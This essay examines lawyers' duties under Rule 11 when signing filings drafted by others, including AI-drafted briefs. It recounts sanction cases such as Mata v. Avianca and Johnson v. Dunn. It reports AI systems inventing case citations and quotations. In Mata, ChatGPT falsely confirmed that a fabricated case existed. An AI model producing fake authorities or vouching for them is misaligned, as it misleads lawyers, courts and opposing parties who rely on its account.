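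John Matheny, a lawyer in North Carolina, let a colleague in Utah add his electronic signature to their clients' filings in *Williams v. The Estates* (2023). The colleague filed a baseless request for legal fees while Matheny was on holiday, and Matheny saw it only afterwards. The judge fined Matheny $2,500 and published the order, reasoning that the damage to his reputation would help deter others.

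Courts do make allowances. Kirk Anderson, local counsel in a California patent case, admitted in 2020 that he had filed a brief without reviewing it. The judge called this reckless but found no bad faith, and fined him $500, half of what the lead lawyer had to pay. Excusing local counsel altogether would be risky. One judge whom Richmond quotes explained that local counsel's signature puts a member of the court's own bar "on the hook" for the promises in Rule 11. If local counsel could rely entirely on the lead lawyer, their signature would give the court someone to contact but no assurance about the filing.

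### Can a signer limit what the signature covers?

Alan Dershowitz, a retired Harvard law professor, tried to limit his responsibility for a court filing by signing it as "of counsel", a label he had long used when he worked on one part of a case. The filing was the amended complaint in a 2022 lawsuit in which Kari Lake and Mark Finchem asked a federal court to make Arizona use only hand-counted paper ballots. Dershowitz had written one of the complaint's 211 paragraphs, on a constitutional question, and was paid for no more than four hours of work.

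The trial judge found the complaint misleading, particularly in suggesting that Arizona did not already use paper ballots. He ordered the lead lawyers and their firms to pay $122,200 and made Dershowitz liable for $12,220 of it. By Richmond's account, the judge accepted that clients benefit from outside experts but pointed out that experts can contribute without signing. He also found that everyone involved had understood the value of Dershowitz's signature, which was an agreed part of hiring him.

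In the Ninth Circuit's *Lake v. Gates* (2025), Judge Gould held that lawyers who sign as "of counsel" must meet Rule 11 like any other signer. A limited role may reduce how much inquiry is reasonable. But the unsupported allegations were central to the lawsuit, and Gould thought Alan Dershowitz, who had signed as "of counsel", could easily have discovered the faults "if he had conducted any investigation at all". Gould added that a well-known lawyer's signature can influence a judge, which makes the promise behind it more important.

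The court nevertheless reversed the penalty against Dershowitz, because it had not clearly stated this rule before. The rule applies only to papers signed after the decision's publication on March 14, 2025. In a separate appeal, the Ninth Circuit upheld the sanctions against the lead lawyers, and in August 2025 it refused to rehear the case, over the dissent of six judges.

Judge Bumatay agreed that Dershowitz should not pay, but he would have held specialists accountable only for their own contributions. He argued that specialists usually cannot make the lead lawyers correct a filing, and that many will stop offering their expertise if they have to investigate every statement in it. He compared them to local counsel and cited a New York judge who had refused to sanction a firm whose role was "essentially administrative". He thought penalising Dershowitz would not prevent any baseless filings.

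Bumatay is probably right that some experts will stay away. But a specialist who can't control a filing can still refuse to sign it, and if the lead lawyers want a famous name, that refusal may make them recheck the filing. The "of counsel" label was also a poor way to announce a limit, because readers could not tell from it that Dershowitz vouched for one paragraph and had not investigated the other 210. A sentence above his signature would have made that much clearer. The court did not have to decide whether such a sentence would work, though its view that every signer certifies the paper suggests it probably would not.

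### Supervising people and checking documents

A partner who does not sign a filing may still be responsible for the people who prepared it. During the *Pavelic* argument, a justice asked whether Rule 11 required anyone other than the signer to supervise. The lawyer defending the firm's penalty admitted that its text did not. The duty to supervise comes from the rules of professional conduct, which states enforce through their disciplinary systems. Most states base these rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules.

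Model Rule 5.1 requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the professional rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. Rule 5.3 creates similar duties towards people who are not lawyers, such as secretaries and investigators, including those at outside companies. Their conduct must be compatible with the lawyer's own obligations.

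Supervisors are liable for someone else's misconduct only if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm and failed to take reasonable action.

Suppose a firm trains its associates to look up every citation and regularly checks a sample of their briefs. An associate ignores the training and drafts a brief that cites a false case. If the associate also signs the brief, partners who knew nothing about it may have done everything that Rule 5.1 requires, although the firm would normally share any Rule 11 penalty. If a partner signs it, the partner has certified this particular brief. The court will ask what the partner did to check it, and describing the training programme will not be enough.

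Conversely, a firm with no procedures may breach Rule 5.1 even if nobody has yet found an error in its filings. Checking a sample is a sensible way to supervise because it shows whether people generally do their work well. But it leaves most documents unread, and a partner who signs one of those is relying entirely on the person who wrote it.

A junior lawyer cannot pass responsibility up to a supervisor either. Under Model Rule 5.2, lawyers must follow the professional rules even when acting on someone's orders, although they may accept a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. One justice in the *Pavelic* argument took a similar view, that a lawyer just out of law school takes responsibility by signing and that a senior partner's instruction to sign is no defence.

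### When courts have accepted reliance

Courts are most willing to accept reliance for facts that the signer cannot practically find out alone, as when the facts come from witnesses to an accident. They are also more forgiving when time is short. Greenberg gave the example of a client who first visits a lawyer one day before the deadline for suing. Levin and Sklar, however, were in a hurry only because they had chosen to be.

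A signer may also rely to some extent on another lawyer's investigation. Richmond cites a 1993 appeals decision holding that a lawyer who receives a case from another lawyer may place "some reliance" on the earlier lawyer's work. In 2010 a Texas judge declined to sanction a lawyer who was in effect local counsel and had relied on the lead lawyer's investigation. Richmond advises local counsel to question the lead lawyer where necessary and, in some cases, to insist on more research before signing. The lead lawyer can do that research, but local counsel must still decide whether it is enough.

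They can hardly decide that without reading the paper. A New York judge wrote in 1985 that local counsel must "at the very least" read what they sign and have a basis for believing that it appears justified on its face. A careful reader will still miss some faults. In a 2021 Minnesota case, the judge cleared a local lawyer who had signed a notice moving a lawsuit from state to federal court. Some of the notice's statements were sanctionable, but a person new to the dispute could have spotted the problem only by carefully parsing a state court order. The lead lawyer had also given assurances that the move was timely and justified.

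Reliance also stops being reasonable once the signer has cause to distrust the other person. Anderson signed a response that misrepresented why the lead lawyer in his patent case had missed a hearing. He told the judge that the explanation had come from the lead lawyer. The judge answered that by then it was obvious that the lead lawyer could not be trusted to tell Anderson the truth.

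## Does a correct result excuse a signer who did not check?

Levin and Sklar, the two lawyers who copied a complaint against U.S. Healthcare, were punished even though no court had found anything wrong with the complaint itself. AI systems will make cases like theirs common. If a system's work is usually correct, a person who signs it without checking it will usually be signing something correct.

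A signer either checked or didn't, and the work is either right or wrong. (For Rule 11, "right" means well enough supported to file, so a paper can be right and still lose.) Three of the four combinations cause little trouble. When the signer checked and the work is right, nobody has a complaint. When the signer made a reasonable check and the work is wrong anyway, the signer has kept the promise. Richmond quotes a 2004 appeals decision under which sanctions do not necessarily follow just because a claim "turned out to be groundless".

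A reasonable check can stop well short of certainty. *Sanctions Under Rule 11* (Solovy, Hirsch and Simpson, 2010) describes a company that suspected a rival's amusement-ride brakes of infringing its patent. Getting a sample or opening the metal casing would have been very difficult, so the company read public documents, looked at the brakes from outside and reviewed photographs with experts. The appeals court accepted this as enough.

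The third easy combination is wrong work that nobody checked, which breaks the rule everywhere. Most hallucinated citations are of this kind. In a ruling excerpted in EDRM's *Well-Reasoned "Hallucination" Analysis* (2026), a plaintiff admitted that he had not checked the citations an AI system gave him, so the judge concluded that he had made no reasonable inquiry.

That leaves work that is right although the signer never checked it. Federal appeals courts disagree about this one.

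### Garr and Keegan

In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare*, Judge Greenberg of the Third Circuit wrote that a correct result does not excuse a signer who did not check. Quoting an Indiana trial judge, he said that "a shot in the dark is a sanctionable event ...". He reasoned that the rule would not deter baseless filings if signers could escape sanctions by luck.

Nobody knows whether Levin and Sklar's complaint had merit. The trial judge dismissed it because of how they had prepared it, and no one filed it again. Judge Roth, who dissented, assumed that it had merit because the trial judge had let an identical complaint stand.

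The leading case on the other side is the Ninth Circuit's *In re Keegan Management Co., Securities Litigation* (1996). Keegan ran weight-loss centres under the Nutri/System brand. It sold shares to the public at $7 each in December 1989, and they reached $10 within a few months. Then customers began suing Nutri/System over gall bladder problems, witnesses told Congress that rapid weight loss could cause gallstones, and the shares lost 90% of their peak value. In early 1991 two lawyers, Elizabeth Cabraser and Richard Jaeger, sued on behalf of shareholders, alleging that Keegan had presented the programme as safe when it knew of the danger or was reckless in not knowing.

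The trial judge threw the case out in 1992 for lack of evidence. He later ordered the two lawyers and their firms to pay $25,000 each, $100,000 in all, because when they sued they could only guess that Keegan had recklessly hidden a risk. By then the lawyers had produced an August 1989 study that suggested a link between weight loss and gallstones, and an expert who said the link was well established before the share sale. The judge conceded that this material would have justified filing the lawsuit, but he ignored it because the lawyers didn't have it when they sued.

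The appeals court reversed the whole penalty. Judge Poole described the trial judge's approach as a "subjective-objective" test, in which the court asks whether a reasonable lawyer would have believed in the complaint, given what these lawyers knew. He preferred an "objective-objective" test, in which the court considers what a reasonable lawyer would have known instead. Under that test, a signer who made no inquiry benefits from the inquiry a careful lawyer would have made.

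This excuse does not cover every lucky result. The 1989 study was already in print when Cabraser and Jaeger sued, so a careful lawyer could have found it. Under Poole's wording, evidence that nobody could have found at the time should not help the signer.

Poole relied mainly on an earlier decision of his own court, which defined a frivolous filing as one that is both baseless and made without a competent inquiry. He also thought that sparing complaints with merit would barely weaken deterrence, while punishing them would produce more side disputes about sanctions. Judge O'Scannlain dissented on this point. As far as he could see, the lawyers had relied on a few news reports and on conversations with injury lawyers who had an interest in related lawsuits. He complained that the majority was allowing people to sue on a hunch.

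Greenberg's reading fits the text better than Poole's. Under the 1983 wording, which governed both cases, the signer certified a belief "formed after reasonable inquiry", and someone who made no inquiry has no such belief. Poole said the text supported him, but most of his reasons were about consequences.

### Which courts follow which view

Poole counted the First, Second and Eleventh Circuits on his side, and the Third and Seventh against. In Calloway's lawsuit against Marvel, the Second Circuit held that if a lawyer showed a reasonable basis for a factual claim before or at trial, nobody needed to examine the lawyer's earlier investigation. The Supreme Court later reversed the decision on the separate question of who pays.

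The position of the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, is unclear. Poole cited a 1992 decision in which its judges focused on the signer's inquiry, but Solovy and colleagues quote one from 1986 that allowed an award of fees only when a failure to investigate "leads to the taking of an objectively unreasonable position".

The Ninth Circuit still uses *Keegan*. It quoted the case's definition of "frivolous" in 2010, and one of its panels applied the same two-part test in December 2023. *Garr* is a published decision that the Third Circuit declined to rehear, though four of its judges wanted to.

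The practical gap has probably narrowed since 1993, when penalties became optional. Before then, the only way a court could spare a signer who hadn't checked but happened to be right was to find no violation.

### What each promise tells the reader

Both courts excuse a careful signer whose work turns out to be wrong, so neither treats a signature as a guarantee that the work is right. Under *Garr*, a signer certifies that they checked the work and that, based on what they found, it is well supported. Under *Keegan*, a signer makes a weaker promise, that they checked the work or that it is well supported anyway, and breaks it only if neither is true.

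People who write certificates sometimes don't distinguish between checking the work and getting it right. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* quotes an order by Judge Baylson under which anyone who used AI in a filing must certify that each citation "has been verified as accurate". A lawyer who looks up a case but misreads it seems to have kept this promise if it means that the citation was checked, but not if it means that the citation is accurate.

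The differences between the three promises are clearest when the work is usually right. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 papers and gets 990 right. One signer checks every paper, corrects nine of the ten bad ones and introduces no errors into the rest. Another signs all 1,000 without reading them.

| Out of 1,000 signed papers | Signer always checks | Signer never checks |
|---|---|---|
| Papers still wrong | 1 | 10 |
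| Broken promises: "I checked" | 0 | 1,000 |
| Broken promises: "I checked, or it is well supported anyway" | 0 | 10 |
| Broken promises: "This is right" | 1 | 10 |

Before anyone signs, a given paper has a 1% chance of being wrong. A careful signer's signature lowers that chance to 0.1%, while a careless signer's leaves it at 1%. If half of all signers are of each kind and the reader can't tell them apart, a signed paper has a 0.55% chance of being wrong from the reader's point of view. The reader then trusts the careless signer too much and the careful one too little.

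A signer who has not checked the work cannot honestly make the first promise, but could make either of the other two in good faith, expecting to be right 99 times in 100.

A guarantee gives the reader someone who will pay for the damage if the paper is wrong. That may be all a reader needs if money can repair the damage and the signer has enough of it. It is much less useful to someone who has lost a case or a job because of the error.

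### The case for judging results

A rule based only on results leaves competent people free to work as they like. An experienced securities lawyer may recognise a sound claim in ten minutes, and a judge who demands proof of research mostly creates paperwork. The rule also limits punishment to papers that could do harm.

Roth also wrote in her *Garr* dissent that the best sign of a poor investigation is usually a bad complaint, and that without one a judge has to speculate about what the lawyer did. She feared that defendants would ask for sanctions indiscriminately, as she thought U.S. Healthcare's lawyers had done by preparing their motion in advance.

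Roth did not think her rule would encourage careless filing. She argued that most shots in the dark miss, so a lawyer who files without checking will almost always be liable to a penalty. That is a fair description of lawyers who sue on the basis of a newspaper article, but it fails for an AI system that is right 99 times in 100, because a signer who never checks its work will almost always avoid a penalty.

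Suppose a check costs $200 a paper and an AI system gets 990 of every 1,000 papers right. Someone who signs 1,000 papers without checking saves $200,000 and signs ten bad ones. Even if all ten were discovered, the average penalty would have to exceed $20,000 for checking to be cheaper. If the system got 999 right, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, found that fines on individual lawyers under Rule 11 for AI-generated citations had ranged from $250 to $7,500. Lawyers may worry more about their reputations than about the fine.

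Someone who judges signers by results can argue that if an error does $5,000 of harm, spending $200,000 to prevent nine of them is a waste. That argument is sound when the penalty matches the harm and reliably follows the error. But in litigation, much of the harm falls on opponents and judges, who never agreed to let the signer save money by not checking.

### The case for judging the inquiry

A court can enforce a duty to inquire before anyone relies on the work. Levin and Sklar's complaint was the third nearly identical complaint against U.S. Healthcare in three days. That was reason enough to ask what the two lawyers had done before signing it, without waiting for the complaint to fail.

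Waiting for errors is a slow way to find out who checks. The signer who never checks has a 37% chance of getting through 100 papers without a mistake (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), and the careful signer has a 90% chance. A client with a clean record of 100 papers would have little idea which kind of signer had produced it, but asking the signer how they checked the latest paper might reveal this in a minute.

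This advantage depends on somebody asking whether the lawyer checked. Judges mostly learn that a lawyer did not check AI output after a false citation has turned up. By then both rules lead to the same result, and *Keegan* offers the lawyer little protection. In a December 2025 case from Oregon, which is in the Ninth Circuit, lawyers had filed briefs containing 15 invented citations. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the judge found that the lawyers had taken no steps to verify the citations, and included Rule 11 among the grounds for sanctions.

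A correct result might excuse more when the citation is false but the legal point is sound. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, dealt with two routine motions containing five false citations. A law firm partner had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points about the exchange of evidence, including that blanket objections are ineffective. Judge Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, thought this too harsh, partly because the motions "did not misstate the underlying law" and the other side suffered little harm. They wanted penalties to reflect the harm done as well as each lawyer's degree of fault.

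By their account, Manasco relied on the court's inherent authority, so the case did not test *Keegan*. Under Poole's approach, the lawyers could have argued that their contentions were warranted by existing law, whatever they had cited. But a judge reads a citation as a report that a court has decided something. These reports were false, and both the opponent and the judge had to spend time searching for the cases.

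### When the machine is more accurate than the reviewer

A duty to check looks increasingly wasteful as AI systems improve, and at some point checking could make the work worse. Suppose the careful signer still catches nine of the ten bad papers but also spoils 2% of the good ones by "correcting" things that were right. That removes nine bad papers and adds about 20, so the reader gets about 21 instead of 10. With these figures, review helps only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 1% of the good papers.

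The objection is stronger for some checks than for others. Looking up whether a case exists almost never introduces a mistake, and it will take little effort however good the system becomes. Second-guessing the system's judgement about which argument is stronger is much riskier if the system has better judgement than the signer.

Even where the objection holds, the signer needs a reason to believe the system is that accurate, and a good brand is not enough. Rodriguez describes a California case, *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, in which a lawyer who had filed a fake citation pointed out that he had used Lexis+ AI, from a well-known legal research company. The judge replied that good-faith use of an AI tool was "no excuse", even when the tool came from a reputable platform. The company had told users to review any citation that appeared without a link.

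The evidence must also concern the kind of work being signed. Rodriguez notes that AI systems had passed bar exams, yet Stanford researchers reported in January 2024 that leading models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of their answers to specific legal questions. Those rates are no guide to current models, but they show that success at one legal task can reveal little about performance on another. A signer's own experience is also weak evidence, since a system that gets one draft in a hundred wrong could easily produce 100 correct drafts in a row.

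Courts do not yet accept such evidence in place of checking legal research. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a judge's view that no lawyer should use generative AI for research "without verifying the results. Period." That rule is sensible for citations. In work where review adds errors, a signer with good evidence about the system has made a kind of inquiry, but into the system rather than the paper. The signer should state this with the signature, because a reader who sees only a name will assume that the signer examined the paper.

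## What have courts done when lawyers signed unchecked AI work?

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, set out in detail what the lawyer Steven Schwartz and the colleague who signed for him had done. Schwartz had relied on cases that ChatGPT invented, and this made the problem famous. He had no evidence that ChatGPT was accurate, had never used it before, and had heard of it from press reports and his family.

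### The first case

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, represented him until Avianca moved the case from state to federal court, where Schwartz was not licensed to appear. Peter LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, became the lawyer of record, but Schwartz kept doing all the substantive legal work.

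In January 2023 Avianca asked Castel to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Schwartz wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point and then asked several times for supporting cases, which it produced, in Castel's words, by "making them up".

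LoDuca signed the resulting document under penalty of perjury on March 1. He had read it for "flow" and serious grammatical errors but hadn't looked up any of the cases it cited. There was no sign that he had asked Schwartz about the research, although he knew that Schwartz didn't practise in federal court.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to get. He had looked for one of them, *Varghese*, and failed to find it, but his testimony left it unclear whether this was before or after the March filing.

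Castel couldn't find the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on holiday. Schwartz was actually the one away, and Castel later found that the lie had concealed how little LoDuca had to do with the work. On April 25 LoDuca signed a sworn statement that Schwartz had written. It came with the supposed decisions, mostly in excerpts. Anyone who read the opening of *Varghese* would have noticed something wrong, because a claim over one man's death turns into a claim by another man whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight.

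Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case existed and was available in the main legal databases. Neither lawyer told the judge about ChatGPT until May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's warning.

Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, which made them harder to impose. When the judge acts first, a signer has no 21-day safe harbour in which to withdraw the paper, so the appeals court above Castel requires bad faith, not just carelessness. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He wrote that an inadequate inquiry by LoDuca might only have been unreasonable, but LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry. LoDuca should have read the cases or taken some other step of his own to check the law. Schwartz's sloppy research alone would not have been bad faith, but he also kept quiet about a case he couldn't find and gave the court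 misleading accounts of his research.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. He added that if they had admitted in March or April what they had done, the record "would look quite different".

### How many cases have followed

In January 2024, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case* described the thirteenth case of AI hallucinations in a court filing that its author, a law professor, had seen in a year. A database started in April 2025 by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of them involve people representing themselves. More than 800,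 about a third, involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) reported the same month in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found 117 in the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. He also doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

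Charlotin's database can't be used to measure how common unchecked AI work is, because it leaves out false citations that neither the opponent nor the judge noticed. It covers decisions in which a court dealt with hallucinated material, plus a few in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The counts for recent quarters may also grow as he finds more decisions.

### Nobody opened the sources

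The simplest failure is to cite a case without ever looking at it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the lawyer Jae Lee appealed after a trial judge dismissed her client's lawsuit because the client had persistently disobeyed court orders. Her reply brief cited a decision that the appeals judges in New York couldn't find. When they ordered her to send a copy, she answered that she was "unable to furnish a copy of the decision", according to MSBA's *An attempt to persuade a court or oppose an adversary*. She admitted that ChatGPT had produced the citation and that she hadn't verified it.

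The judges wrote that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on (quoted by internetcases). Rule 11 governs trial courts, not appeals, but the judges used it to describe the duty Lee had failed to meet. They saw no need for a special rule on AI, because a licensed lawyer should already know that filings must be accurate. They referred Lee to the court's Grievance Panel, which could start a process that might end her right to appear there.

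Looking up the citation would have spared Lee this embarrassment, but the judges asked lawyers to read what they cite.

### Several people signed, and each trusted another

More signatures don't help if every signer assumes that someone else has checked. *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) was a Wyoming lawsuit over a hoverboard that had allegedly caused injuries. Rudwin Ayala, of the large injury firm Morgan & Morgan, drafted motions in limine, which are requests to settle before trial what evidence the jury may hear. He did so at the direction of his colleague T. Michael Morgan, according to the column *Office of Bar Counsel*. The third signer, Taly Goody, was the local counsel whose Wyoming licence had allowed the other two to take part.

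Ayala gave his draft to the firm's own AI platform and asked it to add federal case law from Wyoming. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist. Morgan and Goody signed the documents without reviewing them, as Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* reported.

Judge Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. He rejected the argument that a supervising lawyer was not responsible for a subordinate's draft. In a passage quoted by Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks these cases, he wrote that "blind reliance on another attorney" could be an improper delegation of the duty to inquire. Rankin compared AI output with the highlighted excerpts in an ordinary legal database. A lawyer still has to read the case behind the excerpt, since the words may be the losing side's argument.

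Rankin also applied a stricter test than Castel had. The AI Incident Database quotes him as saying that sanctions did not require "subjective bad faith", so he could sanction Morgan and Goody for carelessness alone. Their clients may have lost the most, because they had to withdraw the motions, which Rankin thought included some good arguments.

A year later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered a longer chain of people relying on unchecked work in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026). Lexos owned patents on changing a cursor's image on a website. Its technical expert had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked the judge to exclude his evidence. Sandeep Seth, who ran a small practice with one paralegal, drafted Lexos's response using generative AI and didn't verify the output. His mother and aunt were both in hospital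 at the time, and both died before the end of the summer.

Four other lawyers could have caught the errors. Christopher Joe, who was in charge of the case, never looked at the response before it was filed. Kenneth Kula was working on a different response, and Michael Doell had drafted some sections of a related brief that repeated some of the same errors. David Cooper, the local counsel in Kansas, received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full, but none of the citations caught his attention, so he relied on Seth and Doell for the accuracy of the citations. The court records still listed a sixth lawyer, who had died more than a year before.

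The judge found that all five had violated Rule 11 by signing, because nobody had verified the citations before filing. She imposed no further penalty on Doell and fined the other four a total of $12,000, in proportion to their roles.

Cooper read the filing, as courts have often asked local counsel to do. Reading used to be a fairly good way to catch careless work, because a colleague who invented a case would probably also have written a poor brief. But AI drafts read smoothly whether or not the citations are real. LoDuca read for flow and found nothing wrong either. To catch invented cases, a signer has to check the citations against a source outside the draft.

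Courts still disagree about how severely to treat local counsel. Goody and Cooper both paid. But in a ruling Law360 reported in November 2026, a Delaware magistrate judge fined two lawyers but not their local counsel, who, like Cooper, had received the brief late.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania had divided the blame similarly in January 2026, in *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot*. It fined the New York lawyer who drafted the filing but not her local co-counsel, and ordered both to send the ruling and their updated AI policies to legal organisations. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) gives the fine as $4,000. The judge faulted the New York lawyer for failing to correct the errors herself and for dismissing a subordinate instead of accepting responsibility for supervising the work.

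It is reasonable for the drafter to pay more, since the drafter knew that the citations came from a machine and the others may not have. But if local lawyers who sign without checking usually pay nothing, a court that requires local counsel gets little protection from the extra signature.

### The supervisor who lent a name

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the Alabama prisoner's case with five false citations in two routine motions, the lawyers all worked for the firm Butler Snow. William Cranford drafted the motions. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added the citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and Cranford filed the motions without checking the citations either. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, was named in the signature block but had not reviewed the motions.

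Judge Manasco penalised all three lawyers, and she expected more from Lunsford because he was senior. As a practice leader whose name was on the motion, he had to take responsibility for its contents, not assume that two experienced colleagues had been careful. She cleared the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and restricted its use.

Good procedures protected Butler Snow but not Lunsford, who had put his name on the motions as well as supervising the work. He could have supervised without adding his name. Many senior lawyers put their names on every filing in a case out of habit, and *Johnson* suggests they should either read the filings or leave their names off.

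### The page that the signer missed

A signer can also review most of a document and miss the part that matters. The lawyer in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (Choe-Groves, 2026) was arguing about claim construction, the stage of a patent case when the judge decides what the patent's words mean. He had an AI system called Strongsuit outline his reply brief, pull helpful statements from a deposition (testimony taken before trial), and then complete a first draft.

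The lawyer edited the draft by jumping from section to section and never read the finished brief through. He believed he had covered everything, but he had missed a one-page section that proposed the wrong meaning for terms in his client's own patent, contradicting what the client had argued all along. According to the parties' joint letter to the court, the errors went beyond that page. Two sections ended by proposing a wrong meaning, and a third had so many errors that he withdrew it.

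None of the citations was fake. When the lawyer discovered the errors, he told his opponents and proposed corrections, and the two sides then informed the judge. The lawyer argued that he had not violated Rule 11, because real law and real evidence supported the brief. He said his conduct was closer to taking a position that a court later rejects.

Judge Choe-Groves did not adopt that argument. She pointed out that the other side had spent time answering arguments that both sides then had to strike, and she faulted the lawyer for filing AI-drafted work without reviewing it thoroughly. But in August 2026 she declined to sanction him, because he had taken full responsibility and disclosed the errors quickly. She contrasted him with Schwartz, who had kept silent about a case he couldn't find, and warned that another AI mistake in the same lawsuit might lead to sanctions.

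It is hard to tell how much the Delaware patent lawyer's candour helped him, since he also had no invented cases to answer for. The Kansas ruling is a partial comparison. Seth admitted using AI and asked for permission to correct his brief, but he asked eight days after his opponent, Overstock, had checked it and exposed the errors, and the judge still fined him. The Delaware lawyer came forward before anyone had caught him, which gives the court more reason to believe that he will come forward again.

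### An English comparison

English courts have reached much the same position without Rule 11. In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), a homeless man challenged a London council's failure to house him. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, drafted grounds that cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies of the cases, Haringey Law Centre, which had hired her, treated the false citations as cosmetic errors and gave no explanation. The first judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

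The case then went to a more senior court, where Dame Victoria Sharp presided. Forey denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it and was not telling the truth, or had deliberately included the false citations. Either would have justified contempt of court proceedings, which can end in prison. The judges chose not to start them, partly because Forey was so junior and there were open questions about who had supervised her. They referred her to the barristers' regulator instead.

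In a second case the court heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for legal research.

The judges said that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before using them in professional work. A lawyer who relies on someone else's research has the same duty. They also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure this happens.

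The main difference from the American cases is that an English lawyer owes the duty to the court as a member of the profession, whether or not they signed the document. The law centre could not avoid responsibility by blaming the barrister who had drafted the document, and a court deciding who should have checked it can look directly at everyone who handled it. American judges reach most of the same people through Rule 11, which covers "later advocating" a paper and allows penalties for anyone responsible for a violation.

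The ruling has not ended the problem in England. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one, a dispute worth about £16 million between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had made up and attributed to a senior judge.

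### Errors that a search cannot find

Most of these lawyers got into trouble because someone searched a database for a citation and found nothing. Avianca's lawyers did this, and so did the judges in *Park*. The search takes a minute, and the result is hard to dispute. Other errors are much less likely to come to light. Hicks lists misdescribed cases, cases that are no longer good law, and weak arguments. A citator (a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision) can reveal that a case is no longer good law, but spotting a weak argument may take a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

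Seth's brief in *Lexos* shows how little lawyers can catch by checking only that cited cases exist. The judge found problems with its use of eleven decisions. One was imaginary, and another was real but had the wrong citation. The other nine would have passed such a check, although the brief attributed invented quotations to most of them. It cited one for the view that a court may admit an expert who used a partly wrong definition, but the appeals court in that case had approved the exclusion of expert evidence because it relied on a wrong definition.

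Overstock's lawyers caught these errors because they had a strong reason to read the cases. Such errors seem to be replacing the cruder ones. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in February that AI hallucinations had become an even greater problem despite years of publicity. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Charlotin's figures may therefore have fallen partly because the errors are harder to notice.

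Some lawyers correct only the errors that a search has exposed. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes one who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

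These decisions hardly ever involve unsound reasoning from real cases, partly because a lawyer whose argument is weak but not frivolous loses without being sanctioned. Castel quoted an earlier ruling that "[m]erely incorrect legal statements are not sanctionable". The error in *Disruptive Resources* became known because it contradicted the client's own position and the lawyer reported it.

Hicks cites research on such errors by Harvey, a legal AI company, which found that even the strongest models sometimes concede points unnecessarily or drop strong arguments from earlier filings. Neither mistake leaves a false citation to find. Opposing lawyers, who catch most of the fake cases, have no reason to complain about a concession that helps their side.

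## Is an AI system like a junior colleague whose work a partner signs?

Partners have long signed briefs in which a less experienced colleague may have misread a case or dropped a good argument. They can't redo all that work, and nobody expects them to. Courts and commentators often tell lawyers to treat AI the same way. Calvert compares the review AI output needs with a senior partner's review of a junior associate's work. In *Ayinde*, the English judges wrote that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister, as Edge (2025) reports.

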